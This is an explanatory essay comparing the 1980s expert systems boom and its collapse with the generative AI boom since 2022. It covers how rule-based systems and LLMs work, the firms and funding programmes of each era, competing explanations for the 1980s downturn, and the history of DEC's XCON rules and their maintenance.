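# The 1980s expert systems boom and the generative AI boom compared

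## What the two booms were

The expert systems boom was a surge of company and government spending on artificial intelligence (AI) that began around 1980 and collapsed in the late 1980s. The generative AI boom began in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and was still going on in December 2026.

The 1980s boom centred on expert systems, programs that reach conclusions in a narrow field by applying if-then rules that their builders wrote from the knowledge of human specialists. The present boom centres on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers rather than on written instructions. It learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and is then trained further to carry out tasks. Because the earlier boom ended badly, people often bring it up when they ask how the present one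 will end.

### How an expert system works

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter by the builders of a Stanford program that advised doctors on infections, divides an expert system into two main parts. The knowledge base holds the rules, and the inference engine applies them. The engine itself contains nothing about medicine or any other subject. Here is an invented knowledge base of three rules for repairing a heating system:

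1. IF the pressure gauge reads below 1 bar, THEN the system is short of water.
2. IF the system is short of water AND somebody refilled it within the past month, THEN the system is leaking.
3. IF the system is leaking AND the pipes and radiators are dry, THEN inspect the boiler's relief valve.

Suppose a user enters three facts: the gauge reads 0.4 bar, the owner refilled the system nine days ago, and the pipes and radiators are dry. The engine compares these facts with the IF part of every rule. Only rule 1 matches in full, so the engine adds "short of water" to the list of facts and goes through the rules again. Rule 2 now matches and adds "leaking". On the next pass rule 3 matches, and the program prints advice to inspect the relief valve.

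Working from facts to a conclusion in this way is called forward chaining. Other systems used backward chaining, which started from a possible conclusion, looked for rules that would establish it, and prompted the user only for the facts those rules needed. Either kind of system could print the chain of rules behind its answer. This mattered commercially because, as Phillips (1999) notes in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, a study of the period's start-ups, users distrusted systems that gave results without reasons.

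Real rules were longer and more hedged. One that Phillips reproduces from Mycin has four conditions: the patient has meningitis, the stained culture showed no organisms, the infection may be bacterial, and the patient has serious burns. The conclusion is only "suggestive evidence" for a particular bacterium.

Knowledge engineers wrote such rules from interviews with specialists. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how the engineer drafted some rules, ran them on test cases, traced each mistake back along the chain to the rule that caused it, and then asked the specialist what needed changing. If the relief valve in the heating example turned out to be sound, the engineer would trace the mistake to rule 3, and the specialist might remember that a cracked heat exchanger also leaks out of sight. The slowness and cost of this work, including the cost of keeping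 the rules current, are usually called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

Because the rules are separate from the engine, a company can sell the engine alone. The Stanford group removed the medical rules from Mycin and kept the rest as Emycin, which could then use rules from other fields. Customers buy this kind of software, called an expert system shell, without rules and add their own.

### The 1980s boom and its end

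Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor behind Mycin, had started in the late 1960s with Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. Prospector, a system for mineral exploration, came from the nearby research institute SRI. These were research projects. The success businesses heard about was XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to turn customers' orders into complete machine configurations.

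Start-ups followed quickly. Peter Hart, who co-founded one, later recalled that a new company seemed to appear about once a week. Four firms led the market for shells. In the table, the founding dates, funding and products come from Phillips, and what later happened to the firms comes mostly from *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), a conference paper comparing the two booms.

| Firm | Founded | Funding by 1986 | Shell | What became of it |
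|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 1979 | $15 million | ART | Acquired in 1999 |
| IntelliCorp | 1980 | $29 million | KEE | Sold its assets to Tricentis in 2019 |
| Teknowledge | 1981 | $17 million | S.1 | Ceased operating between 2007 and 2010 |
| Carnegie Group | 1983 | $11 million | Knowledge Craft | Sold to Logica in 1998 |

Other companies, chiefly Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the programming language of most AI research at the time.

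Government funding began in 1982 with Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, which set out to build a new type of computer around logical reasoning. *Aim of the Project*, a statement from ICOT, the institute that ran the work, calls logical inference over knowledge bases the core function of future computing. The plan was to combine inference with parallel processing, in which many processors work on a problem at once. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the ten-year cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

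That was not a huge sum for a decade of national research, but it alarmed other governments. Feigenbaum, who had helped found Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, campaigned in the United States for a national response and co-wrote a widely read book on the Japanese threat. Britain started the Alvey programme, the European Community started ESPRIT, and a group of American companies set up a research consortium in Texas.

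The largest American answer was the Strategic Computing Initiative, from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA's founding plan, *Strategic Computing*, dated 28 October 1983, proposes three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an automated assistant for fighter pilots, and a battle-management system for an aircraft carrier. The plan budgeted $50 million for the first year, $95 million for the second and $150 million for the third, and estimated a total of about $600 million over five years. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, a review of a later history of the programme, describes it as a ten-year, billion-dollar effort. DARPA wanted the applications to "pull" the research along, so the programme's reputation depended on machines whose success or failure people could see.

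Some researchers were already nervous. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel that Drew McDermott of Yale chaired at the American AI association's 1984 conference. McDermott described a worst case five years ahead: Strategic Computing collapses because the vehicles do not drive, the Fifth Generation leads nowhere, every start-up fails, large companies lose interest, and researchers rename their projects to get money. He said some people were calling this an "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter. He then said he did not think it very likely, "nor even a milder version of it", a remark that people who cite the warning tend to leave out.

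Roger Schank, also of Yale, was gloomier. He expected the AI groups in big companies to disappoint, because many of their members had little training in the field, and expected those companies' presidents to complain to the Defense Department. DARPA's representative, Ron Ohlander, thought government funding would probably continue.

Estimates of the industry's size at its height vary a lot. Phillips warns that reputable magazines printed very different numbers for the same year. She gives expert system sales of $74 million in 1985, while Senator puts investment that year at around $1 billion. In 1986 analysts predicted that the whole AI market would reach between $2 billion and $12 billion by 1990, but by Phillips's account actual revenue was around $400 million.

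The contraction became visible in 1987. Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy that April, and at the end of the year DARPA dropped its self-driving vehicle project. DARPA also began cutting its AI research funding, which hurt the start-ups because the government had been one of their main customers. Palladian, which sold a financial adviser program for $95,000 a copy, closed in May 1989 after raising more than $20 million from investors. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in January 1993.

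The Fifth Generation project ended on schedule in 1992 with a mixed record. A New York Times story that June, reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the project had missed many of its goals and that the government would give the software to anyone who wanted it. Bibel's *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), an outside assessment from the same week, praised the gains from parallel processing and the use of logic as a single framework for designing hardware and software. The two judgements are compatible because the engineers had built much of what interested them, while the computer industry had gone in another direction.

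Communications of the ACM slightly overstates the case when it concludes that the winter took place just as McDermott had described it. The vehicle programme ended and researchers renamed their projects, but not all the start-ups failed. Phillips found in 1999 that most of the firms she had studied survived in some form, usually as a smaller firm or as part of another company. Japan also continued its computing research and had a successor programme under way by 1992.

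A long slump followed. According to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, investors stopped backing AI start-ups, research grants became harder to get, and attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak to a low around 1999. Attendance did not fully recover until the early 2010s. University courses carried on, and in South Korea AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s, so the slump may have been largely American and British. Historians disagree on its length. Senator dates its end to the mid-1990s, when methods that learn from data were becoming more common, while Communications of the ACM puts its length at two decades. The difference depends partly on whether work that avoided the name "AI" counts as AI.

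### How an LLM works, and the boom since 2022

An LLM starts as a network whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are random. During training, software gives the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. After trillions of fragments, the network predicts text well, which requires a good deal of knowledge about grammar and facts. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its replies, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. When a person types a request, the model produces one fragment, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Someone with a failing boiler may well get the advice about the relief valve from an LLM, though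 nobody wrote a rule for it. Senator describes the knowledge in these models as extensive and easy to access, but uncurated, sometimes wrong, and held in weights that people can hardly inspect.

Neural networks date from the 1950s, but for most of their history people did not call them AI. They were a marginal field during the expert systems boom and returned to prominence in 2012, when a network named AlexNet easily won an image recognition competition. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design that today's LLMs use.

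OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Google, Anthropic and Meta released competing models the same year. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to write out its reasoning at length before answering, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model of the same type that anyone could download. GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Over 2025 and 2026 developers put more and more effort into agents, which are LLMs connected to software that lets them run commands, search for information and work through a task in many steps. In December 2026, four years into the boom, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia were earning far more revenue than any seller of expert system shells ever had.

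Senator compares corporate investment in AI of more than $252 billion in 2024 with his estimate of about $1 billion for 1985. US prices roughly tripled in between, so the 2024 figure is around eighty times larger after inflation, although it covers all of AI and the two totals may not count the same things. By his count, the number of papers at the main American AI conference with "large language model" or "LLM" in the title rose from one in 2022 to 264 in 2025. At the first conference, in 1980, eight titles contained the word "expert".

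### Three ways a boom can end badly

People who predict that the present boom will end like the last one may have quite different events in mind.

- A **market fall** is a large, lasting drop in the share prices and valuations of companies tied to a technology.
- An **AI winter** is a period of years in which money and people leave AI research and the AI industry as a whole.
- **Technology disuse** means that customers stop using the technology itself, whatever happens to its sellers.

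Investor losses, research funding cuts and falling demand can each happen without the others. Investors can lose heavily on a technology that customers still use every day, and research funding can disappear while older products still sell.

Expert systems clearly suffered a market fall and an AI winter, but it is harder to judge whether they fell out of use. Customers gave up on Lisp machines and general-purpose shells, and Phillips found that very few of companies' 1980s expert systems had ever gone into regular use. But companies kept using written rules to automate decisions. Senator recounts that Oracle and other database makers built rule processing into their products, and in the 1990s companies sold much the same technique as "business logic". It also became central to network security. In 1994, during the slump, Stanford University News Service still described expert systems as the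 most successful commercial applications of AI research.

No one seems to have counted how many rule-based programs were running before and after the collapse, so the evidence that they survived comes from examples. One of the better examples is i2 Technologies, which a former member of Texas Instruments' AI laboratory founded in 1988 to sell planning software to manufacturers. Phillips classes it as a modern expert systems company. Its 1998 revenue was $362 million, not far below that of the entire AI industry at the start of the decade, though i2's software did more than apply rules and the company did not sell it as AI.

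## The argument that the 1980s cycle is repeating

People who compare the two booms seldom write out every step between the resemblance and the prediction. The full argument has five premises:

1. People expect more of the technology than it can do.
2. Companies buy it because they are afraid of missing out.
3. Their trials disappoint them.
4. The systems that do go into use cost more to run and maintain than the sellers promised.
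5. Investors, research funders and customers take their money elsewhere.

The 1980s fit this list fairly well. Phillips describes customers who bought AI products because of the hype, and few of the systems they built went into regular use. The evidence for fear is the weakest, because a company that buys out of fear looks much like one that buys out of reasonable hope. The clearest case of fear is governments' reaction to Japan's Fifth Generation project. Some investors had doubts early on. At a 1983 MIT meeting on business uses of AI, the venture capitalist Frederick Adler called the field "faddish" and questioned what needs it would meet.

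A boom can satisfy several of these premises without collapsing. Companies may buy a technology out of fear and then find that it works. Or their trials may fail, but investors keep funding the technology because they expect a better version next year. The outcome also depends on whether shareholders, research funders or customers withdraw their money, so two people can accept the whole comparison and still make different predictions.

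It is also doubtful that investors usually leave AI. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese analysis of 914 AI companies, finds that investors have mostly moved their money from one AI theme to another. That is hard to reconcile with the 1990s, when investors stopped backing AI start-ups.

### Who makes the argument, and what they predict

The comparison is older than ChatGPT. *Learning from Artificial Intelligence's Previous Awakenings* (2018), an essay on the history of expert systems, traced much of the enthusiasm for machine learning to the 1970s and 1980s. The boom of 2018 grew into the present one without an AI winter in between, so a resemblance to the 1980s is weak evidence about whether or when a collapse will come.

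Senator offers the most detailed version of this argument. Part of his evidence is that the number of papers with LLMs in their titles at the main American AI conference rose from two in 2023 to 72 in 2024. Titles are a rough measure, since only four of the 23 papers that described applications at the 1982 conference had the word "expert" in the title. The early conferences were also much smaller, so the raw counts can't show which technique took up a larger share of the field.

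Senator argues that in both booms one technique dominates research, attracts a lot of commercial money and needs special hardware, and that working applications arrive later than the research. LLMs first appeared in the titles of papers on deployed applications at a sister conference in 2025, in four of nine papers. He also cites an MIT project's figure that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots are failing.

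He lists substantial differences. LLMs learn from text, so nobody has to write out their knowledge by hand. Their hardware comes from some of the richest companies in the world and works alongside ordinary computers, whereas small firms made Lisp machines in small numbers, mainly for research laboratories. And 78% of organisations already use AI for at least one function.

He then describes three ways in which a boom can end:

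- **Disillusionment** follows when people's expectations were unrealistic. Research funding dries up, companies shut down their pilots, and researchers stop using the term AI in their proposals. Senator puts expert systems here, and his description is close to that of an AI winter.
- **Realism** means that the boom deflates slowly. People learn what the technology can and can't do, and it becomes one component of larger systems.
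- **Explosion** happens when the technology meets or exceeds the expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did.

Senator thinks a slow deflation, rather than a repeat of the 1980s, is by far the most likely outcome, and he says he also hopes for it. He does not rule out that larger models will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with human-level ability across most kinds of mental work. He also describes a route to an AI winter that the five premises leave out. Companies racing each other could deploy systems carelessly and cause a disaster, after which governments would impose heavy regulation and funding would dry up, however well the systems worked.

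Jerry Kaplan, who co-founded Teknowledge, one of the four main expert system shell companies, predicts that the market will fall and cause wide damage. He spoke on a panel about three generations of AI start-ups in October 2025. According to the Computer History Museum's *Is Today's AI Boom Different?* (2025), he said of the current boom, "It's different just like last time," and said that his industry's business model had rested on incorrect assumptions, as the AI industry's does today.

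BBC's *'It's going to be really bad'* (2025), a report from the same week, quotes Kaplan as saying that the collapse will "drag down the rest of the economy". He told the audience that he had lived through four bubbles. He mentions two warning signs: companies announce big projects before they have the capital, and ordinary investors rush to buy into start-ups. Both signs concern finance and would apply to almost any heavily funded technology, so this part of his forecast has little to do with expert systems.

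Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, conceded to the BBC that parts of AI were "kind of bubbly". But he said that something real was happening at his own company, and that companies had never before grown their revenue so fast. Adam Cheyer, who co-founded the company behind the voice assistant Siri and sat on the panel with Kaplan, was optimistic about the technology and pointed out that AI was already solving 50-year-old mathematics problems. Cheyer and Kaplan could both be right, since share prices can collapse while the technology keeps improving.

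The historian Thomas Haigh goes further and expects investors to lose even if the technology succeeds. Haigh wrote the series of columns on AI's history in Communications of the ACM, and its fifth part, *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025), has a table comparing two eras of AI. These are its main rows, slightly reworded:

| | 20th-century AI | 21st-century AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hype | Huge | Spectacular |
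| Computers needed | The fastest | The fastest |
| What the name "AI" covers | An arbitrary collection of technologies | An arbitrary collection of technologies |
| Connection to human thinking | Loose | Loose |
| Main setting | Universities | Companies |
| Main funding | Governments | Investors |
| Where the rules come from | People write them | The system trains itself on a mass of data |
| Use outside the laboratory | Rare | Wide, on big technology companies' platforms |
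| Usual criticism | Empty hype | Too powerful, biased, and under the control of a few rich companies |

The matching rows mostly concern reputation and demand for computing power. The two periods differ in who pays, how people build the systems and whether anybody uses them, which seem more relevant to how a boom ends. The left-hand column describes AI from the 1970s to the 1990s as a whole, so it is a little unfair to expert systems. Companies did buy them, and private investors funded many of the firms that sold them.

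Haigh bases his prediction about investors on earlier cases where people were right about a technology but paid too much for the shares. Railways transformed the United States in the late 1800s, but European investors funded far too many of them, and J.P. Morgan bought up the struggling companies cheaply. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. When Haigh wrote, it was no longer in the top 50, even though its sales and profits had grown.

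Haigh's claim that investors in the hottest areas are always disappointed is too strong. One of his earlier columns contains a counterexample from the 1980s. Start-ups selling relational databases, which store data in linked tables, came out of the same kind of research laboratories as the expert systems firms, and one of these database start-ups, Oracle, is now among the most successful businesses in the world.

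### Why the 1980s boom ended

The comparison is useful for forecasting only if whatever ended the 1980s boom could happen again. People who lived through that collapse or studied it disagree about its cause.

**The technology was too weak.** Kaplan told the Computer History Museum audience that expert systems collapsed because they weren't good enough to do what was promised. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, then at MIT, gave a similar diagnosis at the time. In *AI: Great Expectations*, a column for a manufacturing magazine, Brooks (1988) wrote that the rules represented their subjects too simply, so the systems were "extremely brittle" outside a narrow range. He added that attempts to widen that range had been frustrating, but he still thought expert systems were here to stay.

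One difficulty for this explanation is that the best-known programs performed well at their own tasks. Phillips reports that Mycin recommended antibiotics about as accurately as a physician, and that Prospector performed nearly as well as geological consultants. Senator suggests that the explanation can still hold because the task a system automated was often a small part of somebody's job. Diagnosis, for example, takes up little of a doctor's day, so a program could diagnose perfectly and still save the doctor hardly any time.

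On this account, the 1980s cycle would repeat only if improvement in LLMs stalled before they could do most of the work customers want from them. All three bad endings would then be likely, because customers, investors and researchers would each have a reason to leave.

Phillips mostly blames the companies that sold expert systems, arguing that they were badly run. Many of the founders were academics used to building impressive prototypes for government sponsors. Their salespeople debated forward and backward chaining with customers who just wanted a problem solved. The companies also expected a customer's computer department to install a shell with a little training, but the software was too complicated for most departments to manage without a lot of help.

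The expert systems firms had to supply consultants to get any systems working, and consulting revenue grows only as fast as a firm can hire. Their investors had paid for a software business, where each extra copy costs almost nothing to make, and pressed them for more products. The firms therefore struggled to satisfy their investors while also making their customers' systems work.

The Carnegie Group, another of the four shell companies, earned 90% of its revenue from custom applications in 1986 and had yet to make a profit by 1989. Dennis Yablonsky, who joined as president in 1987, focused it more on sales and marketing, and by 1992 the company had 175 employees and had recorded eight profitable quarters. That supports Phillips's view that better management could rescue an expert systems business. But Carnegie is only one company, and in 1992 it lost the defence work that had supplied 40%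 of its revenue.

If Phillips is right, the cycle will repeat only if today's sellers misjudge their customers in a similar way. LLM companies might find, for example, that every large client needs months of custom engineering before it gets any benefit. Some of the causes she identifies clearly don't apply today. Nobody has to learn Lisp to use a chatbot, and sellers are no longer tied to a type of computer that their customers don't own. Bad management would also be more likely to make the market fall than to make people stop using the technology, since better-run companies could take over the products.

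**Customers couldn't maintain what they bought.** Haigh puts more weight on maintenance. Companies bought software that was supposed to automate expertise, then found they had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems and their infrastructure. Few other companies could afford that, especially since a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages.

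DEC probably got good value. It claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Even at $200,000 each, a very high estimate for 1989, 59 people would have cost less than $12 million. But few other companies had a task as large and repetitive as configuring DEC's computers, so most faced similar kinds of cost with much smaller savings.

Haigh contrasts expert systems with relational databases, which also began with bold ideas that many people thought impractical. But databases needed skilled staff too, so the need for specialists can't be the only difference. In Senator's example of airline reservations, several agents may handle one booking over multiple days, and they all depend on the database. An airline will pay people to maintain a system it can't operate without, but it can much more easily drop an expert system that advises on one step.

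For the 1980s cycle to repeat, keeping LLM systems accurate, connected and supervised would have to cost most customers more than the systems are worth to them. Customers would stop using the systems first, and investors would lose money afterwards.

James Hendler, a computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, proposed a different explanation in *Avoiding Another AI Winter* (2008). *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025) summarises it as three conditions that came together. The US government cut its AI funding in the 1970s, and the damage appeared five to ten years later, when the projects it had already approved ended. Researchers "disowned" expert systems that were working in industry and turned to problems on which they had made less progress. Meanwhile, the necessary hardware became much cheaper, which disrupted the established order in research.

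The funding part of this is disputed. If funding cuts took five to ten years to cause damage, the timing would roughly fit, but by then DARPA had started Strategic Computing and was spending heavily on AI. Haigh also rejects the idea of a 1970s AI winter and describes steady growth in the research community during that decade. DARPA's cuts in the late 1980s are a more convincing cause. Phillips says the firms with the best university connections had won the big early government deals and later struggled to switch to corporate customers.

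Senator's title counts give some support to the claim about researchers. From 1989, a separate conference accepted only applications already in use. The word "expert" appeared in seven of its 22 titles in 1990 and in five of 16 in 1994. Over roughly the same period, expert systems disappeared from the titles at the main research conference. Researchers had apparently moved on while organisations were still reporting working systems.

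Today the equivalent of the DARPA cuts would be a withdrawal of funding by shareholders and large technology companies, which now provide most of it. Government cuts would still hurt universities. For an AI winter without technology disuse, researchers would also have to lose interest in LLMs while customers kept using them. The rapid rise in LLM papers does not suggest such a loss of interest. Wilson warns that deciding whether Hendler's conditions hold at any given time takes some subjective judgement.

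These explanations overlap, and the collapse probably had several causes. For instance, weak technology needs more maintenance, and a badly run company is slow to notice this. Distinguishing the causes matters for a forecast because stronger models would remove only some of the problems. Even with a very capable LLM, a company could spend more on data centres than it ever earns back from its customers.

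### Promises then and now

In both periods, sellers have offered companies skilled work at a much lower price. In a recent post, Brooks recalls that expert systems were supposed to capture everything experts knew and let companies lay off workers. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (2025), he describes the promise of generative AI as plentiful, cheap white-collar labour and notes that some start-ups were worth billions before they had shipped a product.

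The 1980s promises varied in ambition. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred carefully chosen rules could match the decisions of a highly skilled professional, and Mycin had shown that this was close to true for some narrow tasks. Doug Lenat's Cyc project was much more ambitious. Lenat wanted to write down enough everyday knowledge for a program to learn everything else by reading books and newspapers, and he estimated that writing it down would take about 2,000 person-years. Cyc now has 30 million rules, but Haigh reports that Lenat's vision never materialised.

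Strategic Computing's planners also assumed, optimistically, that existing approaches to expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed faster computers.

Sales forecasts were also too high. Phillips cites a 1986 projection that expert system sales would reach $800 million in 1990. The whole AI industry took in about half that amount. *AI memories*, written by someone who worked closely with AI vendors at the time, describes a business that never became very large but attracted more attention than it deserved.

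Today's boldest promises go well beyond those of the shell companies. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted general-purpose superhuman intelligence within a decade. As Haigh recounts, Altman said in 2024 that he expected AGI in four or five years, and Elon Musk said a year or two. Musk's timeframe has more or less passed, and there is still no agreement that anyone has built AGI. These predictions are hard to judge because people define AGI differently, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers the concept meaningless.

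More specific promises also have a poor record. Of the AI promises with target dates that Huxiu collected, only about 10% were kept on time. *When it all comes crashing down* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) argues that marketing has "vastly overrated" current AI. The first premise is therefore true of both booms if it only means that people in the industry promise too much too soon.

The argument is less convincing as a claim about what the technology can do. Haigh, himself a critic of the hype, observes that AI mostly disappointed before the 2010s, apart from the brief success of the expert systems industry. Programs that worked on toy problems failed on real ones. He recalls that the database methods he learned as a student were simplified versions of ones companies relied on, while the AI methods would have failed in serious use. In the 2010s, by contrast, neural networks exceeded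 expectations "in one application after another". They mastered Go, predicted the shapes of proteins, and surprised people by writing poetry and turning descriptions into photographs.

The surprises have continued since Haigh wrote. He thought LLMs were unlikely to produce new ideas and insights because they build up text one word at a time. By October 2025 Cheyer could cite old mathematics problems that AI had solved, and AI has since settled much more famous ones. Haigh also listed driverless cars among technologies that remained elusive despite enormous investment. They now carry paying passengers in several cities, years later than their developers promised.

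Technically successful AI products have not always made money. IBM lost billions trying to build a healthcare business on Watson, the program that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and Amazon lost tens of billions on its Alexa devices. These cases are better evidence for the predicted market fall than for the claim that the technology doesn't work.

Brooks's 1988 column became an accidental test of how well sceptics judge such promises. It cited two old forecasts that had aged badly. Edmund Berkeley had written in 1949 that machines would act as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists, and a Stanford professor had supposedly predicted in 1962 that people would soon talk to neural networks in English instead of programming. When Brooks republished the column in 2025, he acknowledged that machines now take dictation and translate, and that writing programs is one of the more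 consistently successful uses of LLMs. He also admitted that he had exaggerated what the professor said.

Brooks still thinks he was right to call the forecasts unjustified, because they depended on decades of further research and vastly more computing power. This is reasonable, but it makes the speed of improvement very important. A company that bought an expert system in 1984 would have found much the same brittleness in a new one in 1988, whereas a company that gave up on an LLM in 2023 could try a far more capable one in 2025. Many of the early promises about LLMs have therefore become more realistic, although vendors have kept making bigger promises.

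## Hand-written rules and learned knowledge

LLMs have improved so quickly partly because they learn from text. People who reject the comparison with the 1980s often argue from this that LLMs have escaped the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. XCON is a good test case for this claim because the people who built and maintained it published a lot about the work its rules required.

### How XCON grew

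DEC let customers choose the parts of their computers, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. A typical order for its VAX-11/780 had about 90 components, including cabinets, disk drives and cables, and some orders left out parts that the machine needed to run. Staff called technical editors checked each order and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. DEC had tried and failed several times to automate this work with conventional programs.

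John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not the Drew McDermott who warned of an AI winter) took on the problem in December 1978. He called his program R1, and DEC called it XCON. McDermott spent five or six days learning the basics from DEC's staff, read two manuals, and within about four months had a prototype that could handle simple orders. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott recalls guessing that the prototype had about half the knowledge it needed. It had about a third, because the special cases took twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

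A typical rule dealt with a disk drive that two controllers can share. If the program was assigning devices, such a drive had no controller yet, and two suitable controllers were free, then the rule assigned the drive to both.

XCON's first release had 480 configuration rules, according to Communications of the ACM. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) gives a total of 772, including almost 300 more general rules that the program needed to use those 480. The total then fell for a while when McDermott's group rewrote the program in a newer version of its rule language and found that many rules repeated each other or did easy things in a complicated way.

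The later growth took place at DEC. Polit's *R1 And Beyond* describes it from a DEC employee's point of view, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives the highest count.

| Date | Rules | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | About 250 | Prototype for simple orders | McDermott |
| September 1979 | About 750 | After five months of corrections from DEC's specialists | McDermott |
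| June 1980 | About 500 | Rewritten version | McDermott |
| December 1980 | About 850 | New features and missing knowledge added | McDermott |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Covers all VAX-11 models made in the United States | Polit |
| 1987 | 6,200 | After seven years of growth | Soloway and colleagues |

About half of the 6,200 rules changed every year, according to Soloway and colleagues. That is around 12 rules every working day. Some changes corrected mistakes, but many rules also had to be updated because DEC kept bringing out new products and options, which could make a correct rule wrong within months.

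DEC found it hard to take over this work from Carnegie Mellon. Most of the engineers in its first maintenance group weren't AI specialists, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from the university. DEC later set up a training programme with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

### Why a new rule could upset old ones

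As in the heating example, XCON's engine matched the rules against a shared list of facts, and each rule that ran changed the list. Unlike the steps of an ordinary program, the rules did not run in an order that the programmer chose.

A new rule could therefore affect an old one without mentioning it, by adding a fact that the old rule looked for or removing one that it needed. It could also take an old rule's place, because when two rules matched, the engine chose the one that used more facts, on the assumption that it dealt with a special case.

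Two rules that make sense separately can even undo each other's work. Here is an invented pair:

1. IF a module has no place, THEN add a cabinet and put the module in it.
2. IF a cabinet holds only one module, THEN remove the cabinet and take the module out.

Somebody might add rule 2 so that customers don't pay for nearly empty cabinets. But if an order has one module left over, the program will then add and remove the same cabinet forever.

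An engineer who helped move XCON into DEC describes such loops in a reader's comment on *AI memories*, signed only "Jerry". In this account, McDermott would visit DEC, learn some new rules from a specialist and add them, and the program would then go into a loop. People spent hours finding the cause and adjusting rules, and then hit the next loop. All the rules came to depend on a counter called T, which was meant to control the loops by forcing the rules to run in a set order. This gave up much of the approach's appeal, since the engine was supposed to choose the best rule by itself.

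McDermott gives a rosier account in his history, writing that two large additions in 1980 required "virtually no change to the rules already there". Jerry was writing from memory many years later, but McDermott confirms that, as the comment says, ordinary Lisp code did some of the configuration work and rewriting the program took longer than expected. The two accounts are also partly compatible, since a programmer can leave the old rules alone and still need hours to get the new ones to work with them.

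The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of rules. With 250 rules there are about 31,000 pairs, and with 6,200 there are about 19 million. Most of these pairs never interact, but the hard part for a maintainer was knowing which ones did. McDermott calculated in 1980 that, on average, only three different rules could run immediately before any given rule, and three immediately after it.

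Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call XCON's maintenance a "nightmare", even though the program performed well. They trace the difficulty to rules whose purpose nobody had stated. One condition might record a fact about the hardware while another only delayed the rule until some other rule had run, and the two could look the same. DEC eventually designed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it.

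Some of this was the ordinary trouble of maintaining any large program. In a thesis at Brunel University, Bottaci (1985) examined the claim that rules are especially easy to modify. He concluded that rules are easy to extend only when somebody has organised them well, and that other well-organised representations of knowledge are just as easy to extend.

### What XCON was worth

Published estimates of XCON's savings range from $25 million to more than $40 million a year. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives the lower figure for XCON alone. The higher figure is DEC's own and also covers a related system, probably XSEL, which helped sales staff draw up orders. A course text from the University of Auckland describes the $40 million as the cost of mistakes that DEC avoided and adds that DEC spent many millions developing XCON.

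The estimates probably differ because they cover different systems and different years. A figure for avoided mistakes also depends on a guess about how many mistakes people would have made without the program. DEC was selling computers for AI work at the time, so it had a reason to publicise a large number. There was little independent evidence to check it against. Sviokla (1989) notes in *A Field-Based Investigation into the Effect of Expert System Use* that few studies had measured how such systems affected company performance.

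The figure of 59 maintenance staff in Communications of the ACM comes from DEC's own account, *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*. Even at a high estimate of their pay, the staff cost less than half the lower savings figure, so the bottleneck didn't make XCON a failure.

### Knowledge that people cannot state

Maintenance was half of the bottleneck, and getting the knowledge out of people was the other half. Phillips says it was always hard to find specialists who could express what they knew in a form a programmer could use. DEC's specialists swore they had told McDermott everything relevant to two parts of the configuration task, but they were wrong. He came to think that they could supply the missing knowledge only when they saw the program make a mistake.

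The philosopher Michael Polanyi had described the general problem in 1966, when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Riding a bicycle is the usual example of this tacit knowledge, but language has many others. Most English speakers would say "a big red van" and never "a red big van", though few could explain the rule. A knowledge engineer who interviewed them about adjectives would get a poor set of rules, even though they almost never get the order wrong.

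Cyc, Doug Lenat's attempt to write down common sense, was the largest effort to overcome the bottleneck through manual work. Lenat's earlier programs had made promising discoveries and then stalled. According to an essay on neonvagabond.xyz, this convinced him that a program needed a broad stock of everyday knowledge before it could go on learning. By the essay's count, Cyc's 30 million assertions took 2,000 person-years, as Lenat had estimated. That comes to roughly 60 assertions per person per working day.

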